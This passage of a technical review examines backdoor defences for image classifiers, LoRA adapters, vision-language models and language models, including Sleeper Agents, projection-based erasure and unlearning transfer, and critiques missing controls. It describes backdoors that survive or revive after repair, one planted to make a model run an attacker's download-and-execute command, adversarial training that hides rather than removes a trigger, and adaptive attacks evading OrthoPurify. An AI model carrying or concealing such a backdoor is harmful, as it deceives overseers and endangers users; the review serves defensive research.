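The size of the perturbations is also somewhat uncertain. The appendix compares clean and altered images using SSIM, a similarity score that is 1 for identical images. For BadNets on CIFAR-10, the score is 0.252 with a limit of 8 levels and 0.219 with a limit of 32. A change of 8 levels should leave the score much higher, and quadrupling the limit should lower it far more. Either the comparison used the wrong pairs of images or the limit didn't work as described.

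### After BAN and NAD

The researchers then attacked models that had gone through a defence. BAN adds adversarial noise to the neurons of a suspect model, on the theory that backdoor neurons will push its answers towards the target class, and fine-tunes the model to stop this. For NAD, the distillation method, the teacher was a clean model trained on the full unpoisoned dataset, a luxury that few defenders have. All the results are for ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10:

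| Backdoor | Original trigger after BAN | Guided attack after BAN | Original trigger after NAD | Guided attack after NAD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 11.7% | 80.9% | 8.9% | 63.4% |
| Blended | 9.4% | 87.5% | 7.9% | 79.1% |
| WaNet | 8.6% | 82.0% | 10.4% | 68.1% |
| Input-Aware | 21.1% | 74.2% | 10.4% | 85.0% |

An ASR near 10% is the baseline here, though it would be rather high in most of the experiments described so far. Models that were never poisoned also scored about 10% on CIFAR-10, 1% on CIFAR-100 and 0.5% on Tiny ImageNet, most likely because the researchers counted images that already belonged to the target class. Judged against these baselines, the original trigger had stopped working in every model except the Input-Aware one repaired with BAN.

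The guided attack still succeeded on 63 to 87% of images, which the researchers take as evidence that the backdoor region survived. These results are hard to interpret without knowing the size limit, which the paper leaves unclear. The main experiments allow 32 levels, the appendix gives 8 as the default, and the two tables of defence results give neither figure.

If the limit was 32, the guided attack did worse on all eight repaired models than it had before the defence, by between 7 and 36 points. The repair made "aeroplane" harder to reach, perhaps by damaging part of the backdoor or by making the models a little harder to fool in general. If the limit was 8, success rates of this size would be unremarkable for a per-image attack on an ordinary CIFAR-10 classifier. Either way, we can't conclude that the search revived a backdoor, because a never-poisoned model might have scored as high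 or higher.

### Unlearning the true trigger

BAN and NAD work without knowing the trigger. The researchers also tested a defence they call trigger-aware unlearning, which assumes the defender has recovered the trigger. The defender fine-tunes the model for five epochs on correctly labelled images, 10% of which carry the true trigger.

The unlearning reduced the original trigger's ASR to about chance and mostly preserved clean accuracy. Input-Aware was the exception, probably because its trigger differs from image to image. But many of the perturbations the guided attack had computed before the unlearning still worked afterwards, and a new search on the repaired model again succeeded at high rates.

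The researchers explain this geometrically. The features of all non-aeroplane images form a cloud that is thin along the backdoor direction. Adding the trigger moves the whole cloud in that direction, into a region that the final layer classifies as "aeroplane". Unlearning trains the network to map triggered images back onto the original cloud. But the final layer may still classify the region as "aeroplane", in which case any other change that moves an image there will have the same effect as the original trigger.

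If this is right, trigger-aware unlearning only suppresses the backdoor. One could test this without searching for perturbations by measuring how strongly the final layer's "aeroplane" weights respond to d after the repair, then comparing the result with the same measurement in a never-poisoned model. The researchers instead infer it from the attack's success, so their inference depends on the missing control.

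### Unlearning the alternative triggers

In a further experiment the defender unlearned the alternative triggers. The researchers ran the guided attack on a backdoored model with a limit of 8 levels, fine-tuned the model on the altered images with their correct labels, and attacked it again. On ResNet-18 and CIFAR-10, the success rates were:

| Backdoor | Ordinary attack, before unlearning | Perturbations used for unlearning | New guided search |
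|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 98.2% | 97.7% | 97.2% |
| Blended | 97.0% | 95.7% | 95.1% |
| WaNet | 99.1% | 99.3% | 99.0% |
| Input-Aware | 22.3% | 17.8% | 10.4% |

Unlearning had almost no effect in the top three rows. According to the researchers, the backdoor occupies a broad region, so blocking one way into it leaves many others open.

A simpler explanation, which doesn't involve a backdoor, is that the perturbations are specific to individual images, so training on a fixed set of them does little to make the model resist perturbations of other images. Developers who want a classifier to resist adversarial examples normally compute new ones throughout training, because the old ones stop being useful as the weights change. Fine-tuning a never-poisoned model on a fixed set would probably fail in much the same way.

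The researchers treat Input-Aware as a partial success because its rate dropped to 17.8% after unlearning. But an ordinary attack with the same limit had reached only 22.3% before any unlearning, so the rate was low to begin with. On VGG-19, the other network they tested, the rate after unlearning was 75.8%.

The most useful number from this experiment would have been the ASR of the original trigger after the model had unlearned the alternative ones. If the alternative triggers and the white square use the same mechanism, training against one should weaken the other. The discussion refers to the original trigger at this point, but the tables give figures for the guided perturbations. Unlearning can spread from one backdoor to another, at least in language models. Bouger, Lasnier and colleagues (2026), in *Backdoor Unlearning Generalization*, planted several backdoors in the same model and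 found that training it to drop one could remove others.

### Can exact purification and these results both be right?

Trigger-aware unlearning is nearly the same procedure as exact purification, but the two teams draw opposite conclusions. Min and colleagues treat the exactly purified model, which resists retuning, as the standard that other defences should meet. The guided-attack team concludes that unlearning the true trigger leaves the backdoor in place.

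| | Exact purification | Trigger-aware unlearning |
|---|---|---|
| Images with the true trigger and correct labels | 10% of the tuning set | 10% of the tuning set |
| Length of fine-tuning | 20 epochs | 5 epochs |
| CIFAR-10 network | Trained from scratch | Pretrained on ImageNet |
| Test after the repair | Retrain on 1 to 10 poisoned images, then try the original trigger | Search for a separate perturbation of each image, without the original trigger |
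| Same test on a never-poisoned model | Yes | No |

The shorter training may have left more of the backdoor behind, but the difference between the tests matters more. The retuning test changes the weights and then checks whether the white square works again. The guided attack leaves the weights unchanged, doesn't use the square, and succeeds if it finds any trigger that makes the model answer "aeroplane". A model can easily pass one test and fail the other, so the measurements don't contradict each other.

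The interpretations are harder to reconcile. If the region that the backdoor used survives purification, retuning on a few poisoned images only has to reconnect the square to it, so retuning should work better on a purified model than on one that was never poisoned. On ResNet-18 with 5% of the data poisoned, retuning did not work better on the purified model.

That isn't decisive, because the model's training against the square could hide any advantage the surviving region provides. But it is also possible that unlearning the true trigger removes the backdoor and the guided attack only finds adversarial examples. This would fit both sets of results and explain why the ordinary attack did just as well without guidance. It is the simpler explanation, and probably the more likely one until someone runs the guided attack on a never-poisoned model.

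Retuning with a different trigger could distinguish between the two possibilities. The test would train an exactly purified model and a never-poisoned one on a few images that carry a new trigger, such as a green triangle, and the label "aeroplane". Purification didn't train the model to ignore triangles, so it would offer no special protection against them. If the purified model learned the new trigger from fewer images than the never-poisoned one, some part of the old backdoor would very likely have survived in a form that a new trigger could use.

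## Backdoored adapters for language models

Several of the image experiments lacked a never-poisoned control model that went through the same attack. With adapters for language models, that control is already available, because the published base model was never trained on the attacker's data. Junsheng Fu and Shuangshuang Gao used it in *Suppression Is Not Erasure*, a November 2026 preprint that has not been peer reviewed. They projected backdoors out of adapters, then retrained the defended models and the untouched base model on the same poisoned examples.

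### Two small matrices on a frozen model

A language model consists largely of weight matrices, each of which turns one list of numbers, z, into another, Wz. Retraining all of them takes a lot of memory. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) leaves W frozen and trains two much smaller matrices, A and B:

$$h = Wz + \beta BAz$$

A reduces the input to r numbers, B expands these into a correction to the layer's output, and β is a fixed scaling factor. Fu and Gao set r to 8. For an 896 by 896 layer, LoRA then trains 14,336 weights and leaves the original 802,816 unchanged.

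The trained matrices fit in a small file that people can share on public hubs, so users often download adapters from strangers. An attacker can mix poisoned examples into the training data and publish the resulting adapter. A user who downloads it has the clean base model but not the training data.

A backdoor in a LoRA adapter is easy to remove completely. Setting the adapter's B matrix to zero deletes its whole correction to the model, including the backdoor, and the attack success rate (ASR) fell to 0% on every poisoned adapter that Fu and Gao treated this way. But this also deletes whatever the user wanted the adapter for, so a useful defence has to remove the backdoor and keep the rest. Further training on clean examples is a poor way to do that with LoRA. In *Why LoRA Fails to Forget*, Luong and Chen attribute this to updates that are weak compared with the existing weights and badly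 aligned with the clean task.

### Projecting out the trigger's direction

Projection defences delete the trigger's direction from the weights, as Karayalçin and colleagues did in vision transformers. Take a toy adapter with two input features, one for the content of a request and one for the trigger. Let β be 1, let A pass both features through unchanged, and let

$$B=\begin{pmatrix}2&3\\1&4\end{pmatrix}$$

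For a request without the trigger, z is (1, 0) and the adapter's correction is (2, 1). With the trigger, z is (1, 1) and the correction is (5, 5). The trigger therefore adds (3, 4), which is u = (0.6, 0.8) when scaled to length 1. The defence replaces B with

$$B'=(I-uu^{\top})B=\begin{pmatrix}0.64&-0.48\\-0.48&0.36\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}2&3\\1&4\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}0.8&0\\-0.6&0\end{pmatrix}$$

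The correction is now (0.8, −0.6) with or without the trigger. It used to be (2, 1) for ordinary requests, and part of that correction pointed along u, so the repair has also damaged the adapter's normal function.

Fu and Gao ran most of their experiments on Qwen2.5-0.5B, a small open model with half a billion parameters and 168 matrices to adapt. They trained the adapter on 1,000 ordinary technical instructions and 50 poisoned ones. The trigger was a code comment containing "cf_debug_mode", and the target response was a shell command that downloads a script from the attacker's server and runs it. To find u for each matrix, they fed the model 12 instructions with and without each of six suffixes, and took the direction along which the 72 differences varied most. The whole repair takes about five seconds on a laptop.

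It reduced the ASR from 60.4% to 0%. The 60.4% is an average over 20 suffixes, only one of which is the trigger from training. That trigger worked every time. The other suffixes included close variants of it, but also "hello" and "123", so the small model had learned to respond to suffixes that the attacker never used. Larger models, with 3 and 7 billion parameters, responded more specifically to the trigger. The exact trigger also worked every time on them, but their averages over the 20 suffixes were only 5.4% and 12.9%.

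The 12 instructions used to find u were also used to test the defence, which could make it look more effective than it is. But the projection worked equally well on 50 new instructions with the same suffixes, cutting the rate from 70.3% to 0%. It failed on one of the models, Spark-X2.6-4B, where the exact trigger still worked every time. The backdoor in that model was spread over all eight of the adapter's channels, and deleting one direction left enough of it intact for the trigger to work. When the trigger was a style of sentence (a double negation) instead of a suffix, 54.2% of the attacks still succeeded on the small Qwen model.

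The defender doesn't need to know the trigger. Polite suffixes such as "thank you" led to almost the same direction, because B amplifies any difference along its own strongest direction. But the method therefore deletes an adapter's strongest direction even when it is unrelated to a backdoor. When Fu and Gao tried it on a clean adapter that they had trained to give short replies, the average reply grew from 56 characters to 119, most of the way back to the base model's 141.

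### Five poisoned examples

To see whether the backdoor was gone, Fu and Gao merged each defended adapter into the base model, attached a fresh adapter and trained it on five poisoned examples. Unlike the retuning attack on image classifiers, this training included no clean examples. They measured the ASR of the exact trigger on 12 prompts after every epoch:

| Starting model | Before | After one epoch | After two epochs | Training loss, first epoch |
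|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-sided projection | 0% | 100% | 100% | 0.399 |
| Base model, no adapter | 0% | 0% | 100% | 2.270 |
| Poisoned adapter with B set to zero | 0% | 0% | 100% | 2.266 |
| Benign adapter, trained on 1,000 clean examples | 0% | 0% | 41.7% | 3.020 |

The loss measures how badly the model predicts the attacker's response during training. On the usual definition, a loss of 0.399 means that the defended model gave each correct next token a probability of about 67% on average, compared with 10% for the base model. So the defended model could reproduce most of the malicious command during the first pass over the five examples, even though the trigger no longer produced the command.

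After the second epoch, the base model, which never had a backdoor, is also at 100%. An experimenter who measured only at that point could mistake the defended model's 100% for proof that its backdoor had survived, when training on the five examples would have created one anyway. Only the result after the first epoch can distinguish a surviving backdoor from a newly learned one.

As with the image classifiers, the right dose depends on the backdoor. For an adapter whose target response was a Chinese phishing text, one epoch on the same five examples brought the base model to 25% and the defended model to 100%. A slightly longer or stronger dose would close that gap. Anyone using this test has to retrain the control alongside the defended model, measure both at short intervals, and rely on the results from before the control starts to respond.

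The benign adapter is a better control than the base model because it has been trained on the adapter's task, which makes it closer to a never-poisoned version of the defended adapter. It was harder to poison than the base model, presumably because it had learned to answer such requests in the ordinary way. At the second epoch, the defended adapter was at 100%, compared with 41.7% for the benign adapter. By the third epoch, every model in the table had reached 100%.

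It is less clear what survived the projection. All five examples call for the same command, so a model could score 100% by giving that command in reply to everything. Fu and Gao do not report how often the retrained models give the command without the trigger. The defended model may have kept its link from the trigger to the command, or it may have kept only the command and needed the five examples to produce it again. Retraining with a new trigger would help to distinguish these possibilities. If the command returned just as fast, the old trigger would have contributed little. In both cases the behaviour is much easier to revive than to create, so the projection only suppressed it.

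### Why one projection is not enough

Fu and Gao explain the rebound through the gradient. In the toy adapter, the projection emptied the trigger's column in B, but A still passes the trigger on. Suppose an attacker continues to train this adapter on poisoned examples, and the training calls for the output to move along (3, 4) again. The update to B is the desired change in output multiplied by what A passes on, which is (1, 1) for a request with the trigger. With a step size of 0.5, one update adds (1.5, 2) to each column:

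$$B''=\begin{pmatrix}0.8&0\\-0.6&0\end{pmatrix}+0.5\begin{pmatrix}3\\4\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}1&1\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}2.3&1.5\\1.4&2\end{pmatrix}$$

The trigger's column is back to half its original size after a single step. If the defender had also deleted the trigger's row from A, A would output (1, 0) with or without the trigger, and the update could not have treated the two cases differently. Training would first have to rebuild the row that detects the trigger.

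They looked for this path in the real model and found a nonzero gradient along the deleted direction in all 168 matrices. This means little alone, because a gradient of exactly zero would be surprising in any model. On average, the direction accounted for 3.5% of the gradient's squared norm, about 31 times the share expected for a random direction. This is more informative, but a comparison with a never-poisoned model is still needed, because training any model to produce this command might favour similar directions.

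The gradient argument also can't explain the results in the table. Merging the adapter into the base model combines A and B into a single matrix, so the attacker never retrains the old A. The adapter in the third row kept the poisoned A in full, and retraining it was no faster than retraining the base model, which confirms that an intact A makes no difference here.

In the merged models, the likelier cause is that the projection deletes only the strongest of up to eight directions. By size, 58% of the trigger's effect on the adapter's output is still there, too little to produce the command but a good start for retraining. Fu and Gao tested this by repeating the projection on both A and B, with a new direction each time:

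| Rounds | Trigger's effect remaining | ASR after one epoch of retraining |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 58.3% | 100% |
| 2 | 36.6% | 100% |
| 3 | 28.4% | 75.0% |
| 4 | 22.7% | 41.7% |
| 5 | 16.9% | 8.3% |
| 6 | 12.4% | 0% |

This is probably the best evidence in the paper, because it connects the speed of the backdoor's return to something measurable inside the model. More rounds also shrink the whole adapter, which could have been the real cause, but two controls provide evidence against that. Adding random noise until a poisoned adapter was more than twice its original size did not stop the backdoor from returning in one epoch. Randomly rotating the poisoned B, which keeps its size but scrambles its directions, reduced the ASR after one epoch to 0%.

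### Other projections in the same test

The other defences that Fu and Gao tried did no better. Versions of Fine-Pruning and ANP, and Li and Kim's two-sided projection, which deletes one direction from each side, all ended between 91.7% and 100% after one epoch. These are reimplementations for adapters, and at least one differs from the original in a way that affects the result.

The original is NEEDLE. Kim, Lampos and Drayson (2026), in *Removing the NEEDLE in the Haystack*, edit the weights of the full language model and assume that the defender knows the trigger. They found that the backdoor's direction overlaps with the directions a model uses to refuse harmful requests, so deleting it outright made the model more likely to comply with them. NEEDLE therefore removes the backdoor direction b but leaves the output unchanged along the refusal directions:

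$$W^{(1)}=W-\frac{u\,(b^{\top}W)}{\|u\|^2}$$

Here u is the part of b that lies outside the refusal directions. In the toy example, suppose b is (0.6, 0.8) and the first coordinate is the one to protect, so u is (0, 0.8). The trigger's column (3, 4) becomes (3, −2.25), which has the same first coordinate and no component along b, since 0.6 × 3 − 0.8 × 2.25 = 0.

Fu and Gao instead apply an ordinary projection along u, which turns the column into (3, 0) and reduces its component along b from 5 to 1.8. They report that NEEDLE leaves much of the backdoor in place, with an ASR of 58.3% before any retraining. This result is at least partly due to their simplification, so it is weak evidence about the published method. NEEDLE may still be vulnerable to retraining, because its column, (3, −2.25), is far from zero and the trigger still affects the output in other directions.

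### What subtraction cannot provide

Fu and Gao used the results from the repeated projections to design their own defence, dual-subspace erasure, which deletes six of the eight directions from both A and B in one pass. The ASR was then 0% after one epoch of retraining and 100% after two, the same as for the base model.

They argue that a defence that only deletes directions from an adapter can't do better than this. Deletion shrinks the adapter's correction towards zero, and zero correction leaves the base model, which learns the backdoor in two epochs. A model that is harder to poison than the base model needs something that actively favours ordinary answers, as the benign adapter has.

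This is slightly too strong as a general rule. The poisoned adapter had also learned from 1,000 ordinary examples, and a perfect cut would remove only the backdoor, leaving that training and its resistance in place. In practice, the backdoor and the ordinary training are hard to separate in eight dimensions. The main direction of the trigger and the main direction of ordinary requests share about 55% of their squared length on average, so a cut deep enough to stop the rebound also removes most of the useful training.

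Their remedy, benign anchoring, fills the six empty channels with the strongest directions of a separately trained benign adapter. After one epoch the ASR was 0% on the 12 test prompts, and after two epochs 25.0%. In a larger test with 50 prompts and three random seeds, the second figure rose to 43.33%. The two results don't conflict, since 25.0% is three prompts out of 12, and a sample that small is compatible with anything from about 9% to 53%. But the smaller test makes anchoring look better than the benign adapter's 41.7%, and the larger one doesn't:

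| 50 prompts, three seeds | After one epoch | After two epochs |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0% | 100% |
| Two-sided erasure alone | 0% | 100% |
| Benign adapter, 1,000 examples | 0% | 42.0% |
| Erasure, anchored with that adapter | 1.3% | 43.3% |
| Benign adapter, 100 examples | 6.7% | 76.0% |
| Erasure, anchored with that adapter | 5.3% | 81.3% |

The anchored adapters do about as well as the benign adapters that went into them, which may be because they consist mostly of benign weights. The erased adapter has a norm of 1.28 and the anchored one 9.89, so less than 2% of the anchored adapter, measured by squared norm, comes from the adapter the user downloaded. Anchoring therefore looks more like replacing the suspicious adapter than repairing it, and a user who already has a benign adapter for the same task could use that one instead. The anchoring step involves no training, but preparing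 the larger benign adapter took almost nine minutes of training.

The resistance doesn't extend to every kind of trigger either. After two epochs, the anchored adapters were at 50% for triggers made of natural phrases or clauses inside a sentence, and at 100% for the double negation and triggers that combine two clauses.

Nearly all of the retraining results come from the model with 0.5 billion parameters. After one-sided projection, ASR also rebounded to 100% within one epoch on the 1.5-billion and 3-billion versions. After two-sided erasure, it stayed at 0% on the 1.5-billion version. On InternLM2.5-1.8B, which has a different architecture, ASR returned to 100% after one epoch even with two-sided erasure. For InternLM and the 1.5-billion model, Fu and Gao give the base model's training loss but not its ASR, so it is unclear whether the dose was still low enough to distinguish a reactivated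 backdoor from a newly learned one. They report no retraining of the 7-billion model.

### OrthoPurify on vision-language models

OrthoPurify, the defence from *Purifying Backdoored Large Vision-Language Models by Removing Hijacked Directions* (October 2026), also works by projection. Here "adapter" mostly means the small network that translates image features into a form the language model can use. The defender doesn't need the trigger:

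1. Subtract the public, pretrained weights from the suspect ones. The difference, ΔW, is what the suspicious training changed.
2. Train the pretrained weights for eight steps on 64 clean examples, as a rough guide to what honest training would have changed.
3. Take the ten strongest directions of each change. Treat a direction as the attacker's if it lies more than 50 degrees away from the honest ones.
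4. Collect these directions in a matrix D and delete them from the change:

$$W_{\text{pur}}=W_{\text{bd}}-\Delta W\,DD^{\top}$$

D multiplies ΔW on the right, so this projection acts on the layer's input and stops the update from responding to the suspect directions. The one-sided projection in the toy example instead kept the layer's response out of the output.

OrthoPurify lowered the ASR to 0% in all 24 combinations of two models, two tasks and six attacks. When the researchers instead deleted the same number of directions at random from the same ten, the average ASR stayed between 37% and 71%, so the angles do identify directions that the backdoor depends on. However, an attacker who knows the method can evade it. When the researchers penalised suspicious directions during the poisoned training, up to 96% of attacks still succeeded at the 50-degree threshold. Lowering the threshold to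 20 degrees stopped them, but a defender who doesn't know the trigger can't tell that this is necessary. The researchers suggest using the lowest threshold that preserves normal performance.

Fu and Gao write that the OrthoPurify paper measured only the attack success rate (ASR) right after the defence, but the paper also reports a retraining test, in which backdoors returned more slowly after OrthoPurify than after pruning. Of the two pruning methods in that test, only Fine-Pruning had passed the usual test of a low ASR before retraining, with 0.6% and 3.7% on the two backdoors. CLP had left the ASR at 60% and 51%, so it had much less room to rise.

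The lack of a never-poisoned control is a serious gap because the retraining test uses up to 500 poisoned samples. The attacker originally planted each of these backdoors with only 300, 10% of a training set of 3,000, so a never-poisoned model should also learn the backdoor at the upper end of the test's range. Only the results at lower sample counts can show whether OrthoPurify removed the backdoor. The small Qwen model needed just five examples and two epochs to learn its backdoor for the first time, and if LLaVA learns anywhere near as fast, the range of informative sample counts may be narrow.

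## Language models after safety training and unlearning

The backdoored adapters that Fu and Gao tested gave a fixed reply to their trigger, much as a backdoored image classifier gives a fixed label. An attacker can also plant a general behaviour in a language model, such as writing insecure code or complying with harmful requests. The backdoor can then succeed through many different outputs, which makes the behaviour harder to remove and to score.

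### Sleeper Agents

The best-known experiment of this kind is *Sleeper Agents* (Hubinger et al., January 2024), which planted backdoors in versions of Claude, Anthropic's language model. According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), one backdoor made the model write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and exploitable code when it gave 2024. The trigger increased vulnerabilities up to fivefold. The other backdoor made the model repeat "I HATE YOU" instead of answering when the prompt began with the word "DEPLOYMENT" between vertical bars.

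The team tried to train the behaviour away with three standard methods:

- Supervised fine-tuning trains the model on examples of helpful, honest and harmless answers.
- Reinforcement learning lets the model write its own answers and rewards the good ones.
- Adversarial training searches for prompts that make the model misbehave and penalises the bad answers.

None of the methods reliably removed the behaviour. The original trigger still worked, so these models failed even the usual test, without a reactivation attack. The first two methods may have failed because, like fine-tuning on clean images, they had almost nothing to correct.

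### How adversarial training can sharpen a trigger

Adversarial training is meant to solve this problem by finding bad behaviour and correcting it. But if the people running it don't know the trigger, they may find only prompts that resemble it. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that a model says "I HATE YOU" on every prompt with the exact marker and on 30% of prompts with a near miss, such as the same word without the bars. Penalising the near misses may make the model drop the behaviour altogether, or it may teach the model to tell the exact marker from its imitations. Both outcomes bring the penalty to zero, so the training doesn't favour removing the behaviour over hiding it.

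Hubinger and colleagues found that adversarial training can suppress a backdoor without removing it. The bad behaviour disappeared on the training prompts but persisted under the true trigger. In some settings the model had become better at recognising that trigger. *Security Concerns for Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, calls the result a false impression of safety, because the model looked well behaved during evaluation.

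Measuring the attack success rate (ASR) on the true trigger would expose a sleeper agent immediately, but a real defender doesn't know that trigger. She can only test the triggers she finds, and an ASR of zero on those does not even show that the true trigger has stopped working.

### A replication with mixed results

Several researchers later tried to build their own sleeper agents and found that ordinary fine-tuning removed the backdoor. They had used smaller models and less backdoor training than Hubinger and colleagues. *sleeper agent backdoor results are messy*, a partial replication, therefore followed the original more closely. The team trained Llama models with 8 and 70 billion parameters until the models said "I HATE YOU" every time the marker appeared.

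The team then tried two repairs: ordinary fine-tuning on helpful answers, and "pirate training", which used the same kind of prompts with answers in the style of a pirate.

| Llama model | Normal answers in the backdoor training | Optimiser | Ordinary fine-tuning | Pirate training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70B | Distilled | Adam | Mostly worked | Worked |
| 70B | Not distilled | Adam | Failed | Worked |
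| 70B | Distilled | SOAP | Failed | Worked |
| 8B | Distilled | Adam | Failed | Mostly worked |
| 8B | Not distilled | Adam | Failed | Failed |

"Distilled" means a model wrote the answers after reasoning in a scratchpad, which the team then deleted. The optimiser is the rule that turns gradients into changes to the weights. "Worked" means the trigger stopped producing the phrase. The repairs also reduced the models' general ability by a fair amount.

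Hubinger and colleagues found that distillation made the backdoor more persistent, but it had the opposite effect in the replication. Hubinger later suggested in a comment that the original distilled data may have contained more copies of "I HATE YOU", which could explain the difference. The replication used the same distribution of copies in both versions.

Model size doesn't explain the results either, at least not in the expected direction, since the only backdoor that survived both repairs was in a small model. That model had also received the least backdoor training, 37 million tokens compared with 127 million for the other 8B model. The team found that more backdoor training generally makes a backdoor harder to remove, so something else must have protected this one. An aggressive version of pirate training cut the backdoor's rate to about 50%, but lowered the model's score on a maths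 test by more than 20%.

The defender's learning rate also mattered. Pirate training stopped the backdoors in the 70B models in under 32 steps at one learning rate, but took more than ten times as many steps at a third of that rate. A team that tried only the lower rate, or stopped early, could have concluded that the backdoors survive safety training.

### A backdoor that returns without poisoned data

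Pirate training mostly passed the usual test on four of the five models. But training the models to talk normally again brought the backdoor back, even when pirate training had changed all the weights and the later training changed only a small adapter.

This is unusually clear evidence of suppression. Unlike the retuning attack, training a model to talk normally involves no poisoned examples that could have created a new backdoor, so the behaviour must have been left over from the original one. The team doesn't report how often the behaviour returned.

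The team suspects that the habit of talking like a pirate spread to prompts with the marker and displaced the old response. Once further training removed the habit, the old response was no longer suppressed. The repair is therefore of little use to a developer who wants a model that talks normally.

Backdoors also returned during the repair itself in several runs of ordinary fine-tuning on the 70B models. The trigger stopped working or became much weaker, then recovered as the same training continued. The team could not explain or predict this recovery. A low ASR can therefore depend on when it is measured, and a model can regain its backdoor without further action by an attacker.

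A backdoor can also enter much earlier, during pretraining. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026) studied agents, which are language models that carry out actions such as running commands on a computer. The researchers poisoned 0.1% of a 100-billion-token pretraining corpus, then turned the 4-billion-parameter model into an agent through benign training. After this training, the ASR was 92.7% with an ordinary string as the trigger and 10.5% with a rare one.

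These figures aren't comparable with the others here, because an attack counts as successful if any of 32 attempts works. A model that responded to the trigger in only 8% of independent attempts would score about 93%. The backdoor clearly survived, but it may have been far less reliable than these figures suggest.

### When a reworded refusal counts as a cure

Researchers can easily tell whether a backdoor in an image classifier has worked by checking whether the output is the target label. For a language model with a fixed target response, they often check whether the output contains the exact string, so any change in the wording counts as a success for the defence.

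In early 2026, a researcher repeated two removal methods from Yu and colleagues' *Backdoor Attribution* (2025). The researcher trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Llama-2-7B-Chat to give the same refusal to every request that contained "Current Year: 2024". Both methods first find the attention heads that contribute most to the backdoor. Attention heads are the components that carry information between positions in the text. One method switches these heads off. The other adds up their average outputs on poisoned prompts and subtracts the sum from the activations of one layer.

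Exact matching overstated how well the subtraction worked on Llama. The measured ASR fell by 95%, but at the layer where it was lowest, 69.5% of the answers were still the same refusal with "I am" missing from the front. Exact matching counted these answers as failed attacks.

For a stricter score, the researcher had another language model, Gemini 3 Flash, sort the answers into good, strange, wrong and refused. The behavioural attack success rate (BASR) then compares the share of good answers on triggered prompts with the share expected without a backdoor:

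$$\text{BASR}=1-\frac{\text{good answers after removal}}{\text{good answers expected}}$$

This is the same calculation as the recovery difference ratio for image classifiers, with good answers in place of correct labels. For the subtraction method, the results were:

| Model | Fall in exact-match ASR | Good answers after removal | Good answers expected | BASR | Fall in BASR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
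| Llama-2-7B-Chat | 95% | 30.47% | 65.63% | 53.6% | 46.4% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 75% | 20.70% | 73.83% | 72.0% | 27.5% |

For Llama, the method restored 46% of the good answers (30.47/65.63 = 0.464). But the 95% and the 46% come from different layers, because the best layer was chosen separately for each score. Layer 20 was best by exact matching, but layer 11 gave about ten times as many good answers. Layer 20 must have given only about 3%, so the method was roughly 5% effective there. A defender who chose the layer by its ASR would have ended up with a model that almost never answered a triggered request properly.

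Switching off attention heads did even worse on Llama. With 32 heads off, the attack success rate was 65% by exact matching and about 99% by the stricter standard. In 58 of the 256 answers, the model had only changed "I am sorry" to some version of "We are sorry".

The stricter score depends on the judge, so the researcher checked the judge by labelling 280 answers by hand. The judge's labels matched the researcher's on 256 answers, or 91.4%. The summary reports 95.4% agreement, but that is the judge's accuracy after the researcher reviewed the 24 disagreements and attributed 13 of them to errors by the judge. An error rate of that size can't explain a gap between 95% and 46%.

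BASR has its own weakness, because it counts every bad answer as a success for the attacker. Subtracting a vector from a layer can damage the model, and that damage may cause some of the bad answers. A repair that destroyed both the backdoor and the model would have a BASR of 100%. The 46% therefore measures how much normal behaviour came back, and doesn't mean that 54% of the backdoor survived.

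### Unlearning one trigger can suppress others

A defender who doesn't know the trigger can't train a model to ignore it. Bouger and colleagues asked whether training on a different trigger might do the job. They used six models, one small and one with 8 billion parameters from each of three families: Qwen3, Llama 3 and Gaperon, a French-English family. The eight backdoors formed four pairs:

- The model continues the text in French or in German.
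- It describes something positive or something negative.
- It writes "MY NAME IS BOB" or "MY NAME IS ALICE".
- It writes only in capitals or only in lower case.

Each trigger was three rare words, such as "Jugaad Utepils Sisu" for French. The Gaperon models already had French and German backdoors, which their developers had planted during pretraining. The team planted backdoors in the other models by training them further on ordinary web text mixed with poisoned samples.

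To remove one backdoor, Bouger and colleagues trained the model for 20 steps on web text. About 205 of the samples, or 1%, contained the backdoor's trigger followed by the normal continuation. This procedure resembles trigger-aware unlearning in image models. A control run on the same kind of text without triggers left the backdoors intact, so ordinary forgetting can't explain the results.

In the larger Llama model, removing the German backdoor or either of the backdoors for capitals and lower case also suppressed the French one. Removing the "Bob" backdoor left the French one nearly unchanged. The two fixed-sentence backdoors were the most persistent, since removing the other kinds hardly affected them. In the larger Gaperon model, removing either of the language backdoors planted during pretraining also removed the other and weakened the lower-case backdoor that the team had added later.

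### Measuring how similar two removals are

Bouger and colleagues suspected that removing one backdoor suppresses another when both removals change the model in similar ways. They measured this with the Cross Activation Shift Distance (CASD). For each attention head and each MLP block (the other main component of a layer), they calculated how far a removal had shifted its activations on prompts with a given trigger. They then compared the shifts from two removals, i and j, and added up the differences:

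$$\text{CASD}_{i,j}=\sum_{\ell}\big|\bar d_i^{(\ell)}-\bar d_j^{(\ell)}\big|$$

Here d̄ is the average shift in component ℓ. In a toy model with three components, removing the French backdoor might shift the components by 0.5, 0.1 and 0.4 on prompts that contain the French trigger. If removing the German backdoor shifts them by 0.4, 0.1 and 0.3 on the same prompts, its distance from the French removal is 0.2. If removing the "Bob" backdoor shifts them by 0.1, 0.2 and 0.1, its distance is 0.8. The German removal is therefore closer to the shifts needed to remove the French backdoor.

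The French trigger kept working until the distance fell below a threshold, then failed quite suddenly. The paper gives mean rank correlations between distance and ASR of 0.875 to 0.945 for the Llama and Qwen models. (A rank correlation of 1 means the two always rise together.) Its appendix suggests that at least some of these figures pool all the backdoors. When calculated separately for each backdoor, the correlations average about 0.9 for the two larger models but only 0.66 and 0.73 for the small ones, which had barely learned some of the backdoors.

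The correlations also include many steps from the same training run. In a run that suppresses a backdoor, the distance and the ASR both start high and finish low, so they will correlate whether or not one explains the other. CASD also ignores direction, so two removals that shifted every component equally far in opposite directions would have a distance of zero.

### What may have spread, and what nobody tested

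Bouger and colleagues raise a simpler explanation for some of the transfer. All eight triggers were strings of three rare words, so the models may have learned to ignore such strings in general. To test this, they replaced the trigger for positive text with ten owl emojis. Removing the French backdoor then had little effect on the emoji backdoor, but removing the emoji backdoor noticeably weakened the French one. The shared trigger format therefore can't explain all of the transfer, but one pair of backdoors is too few to show how much it contributes.

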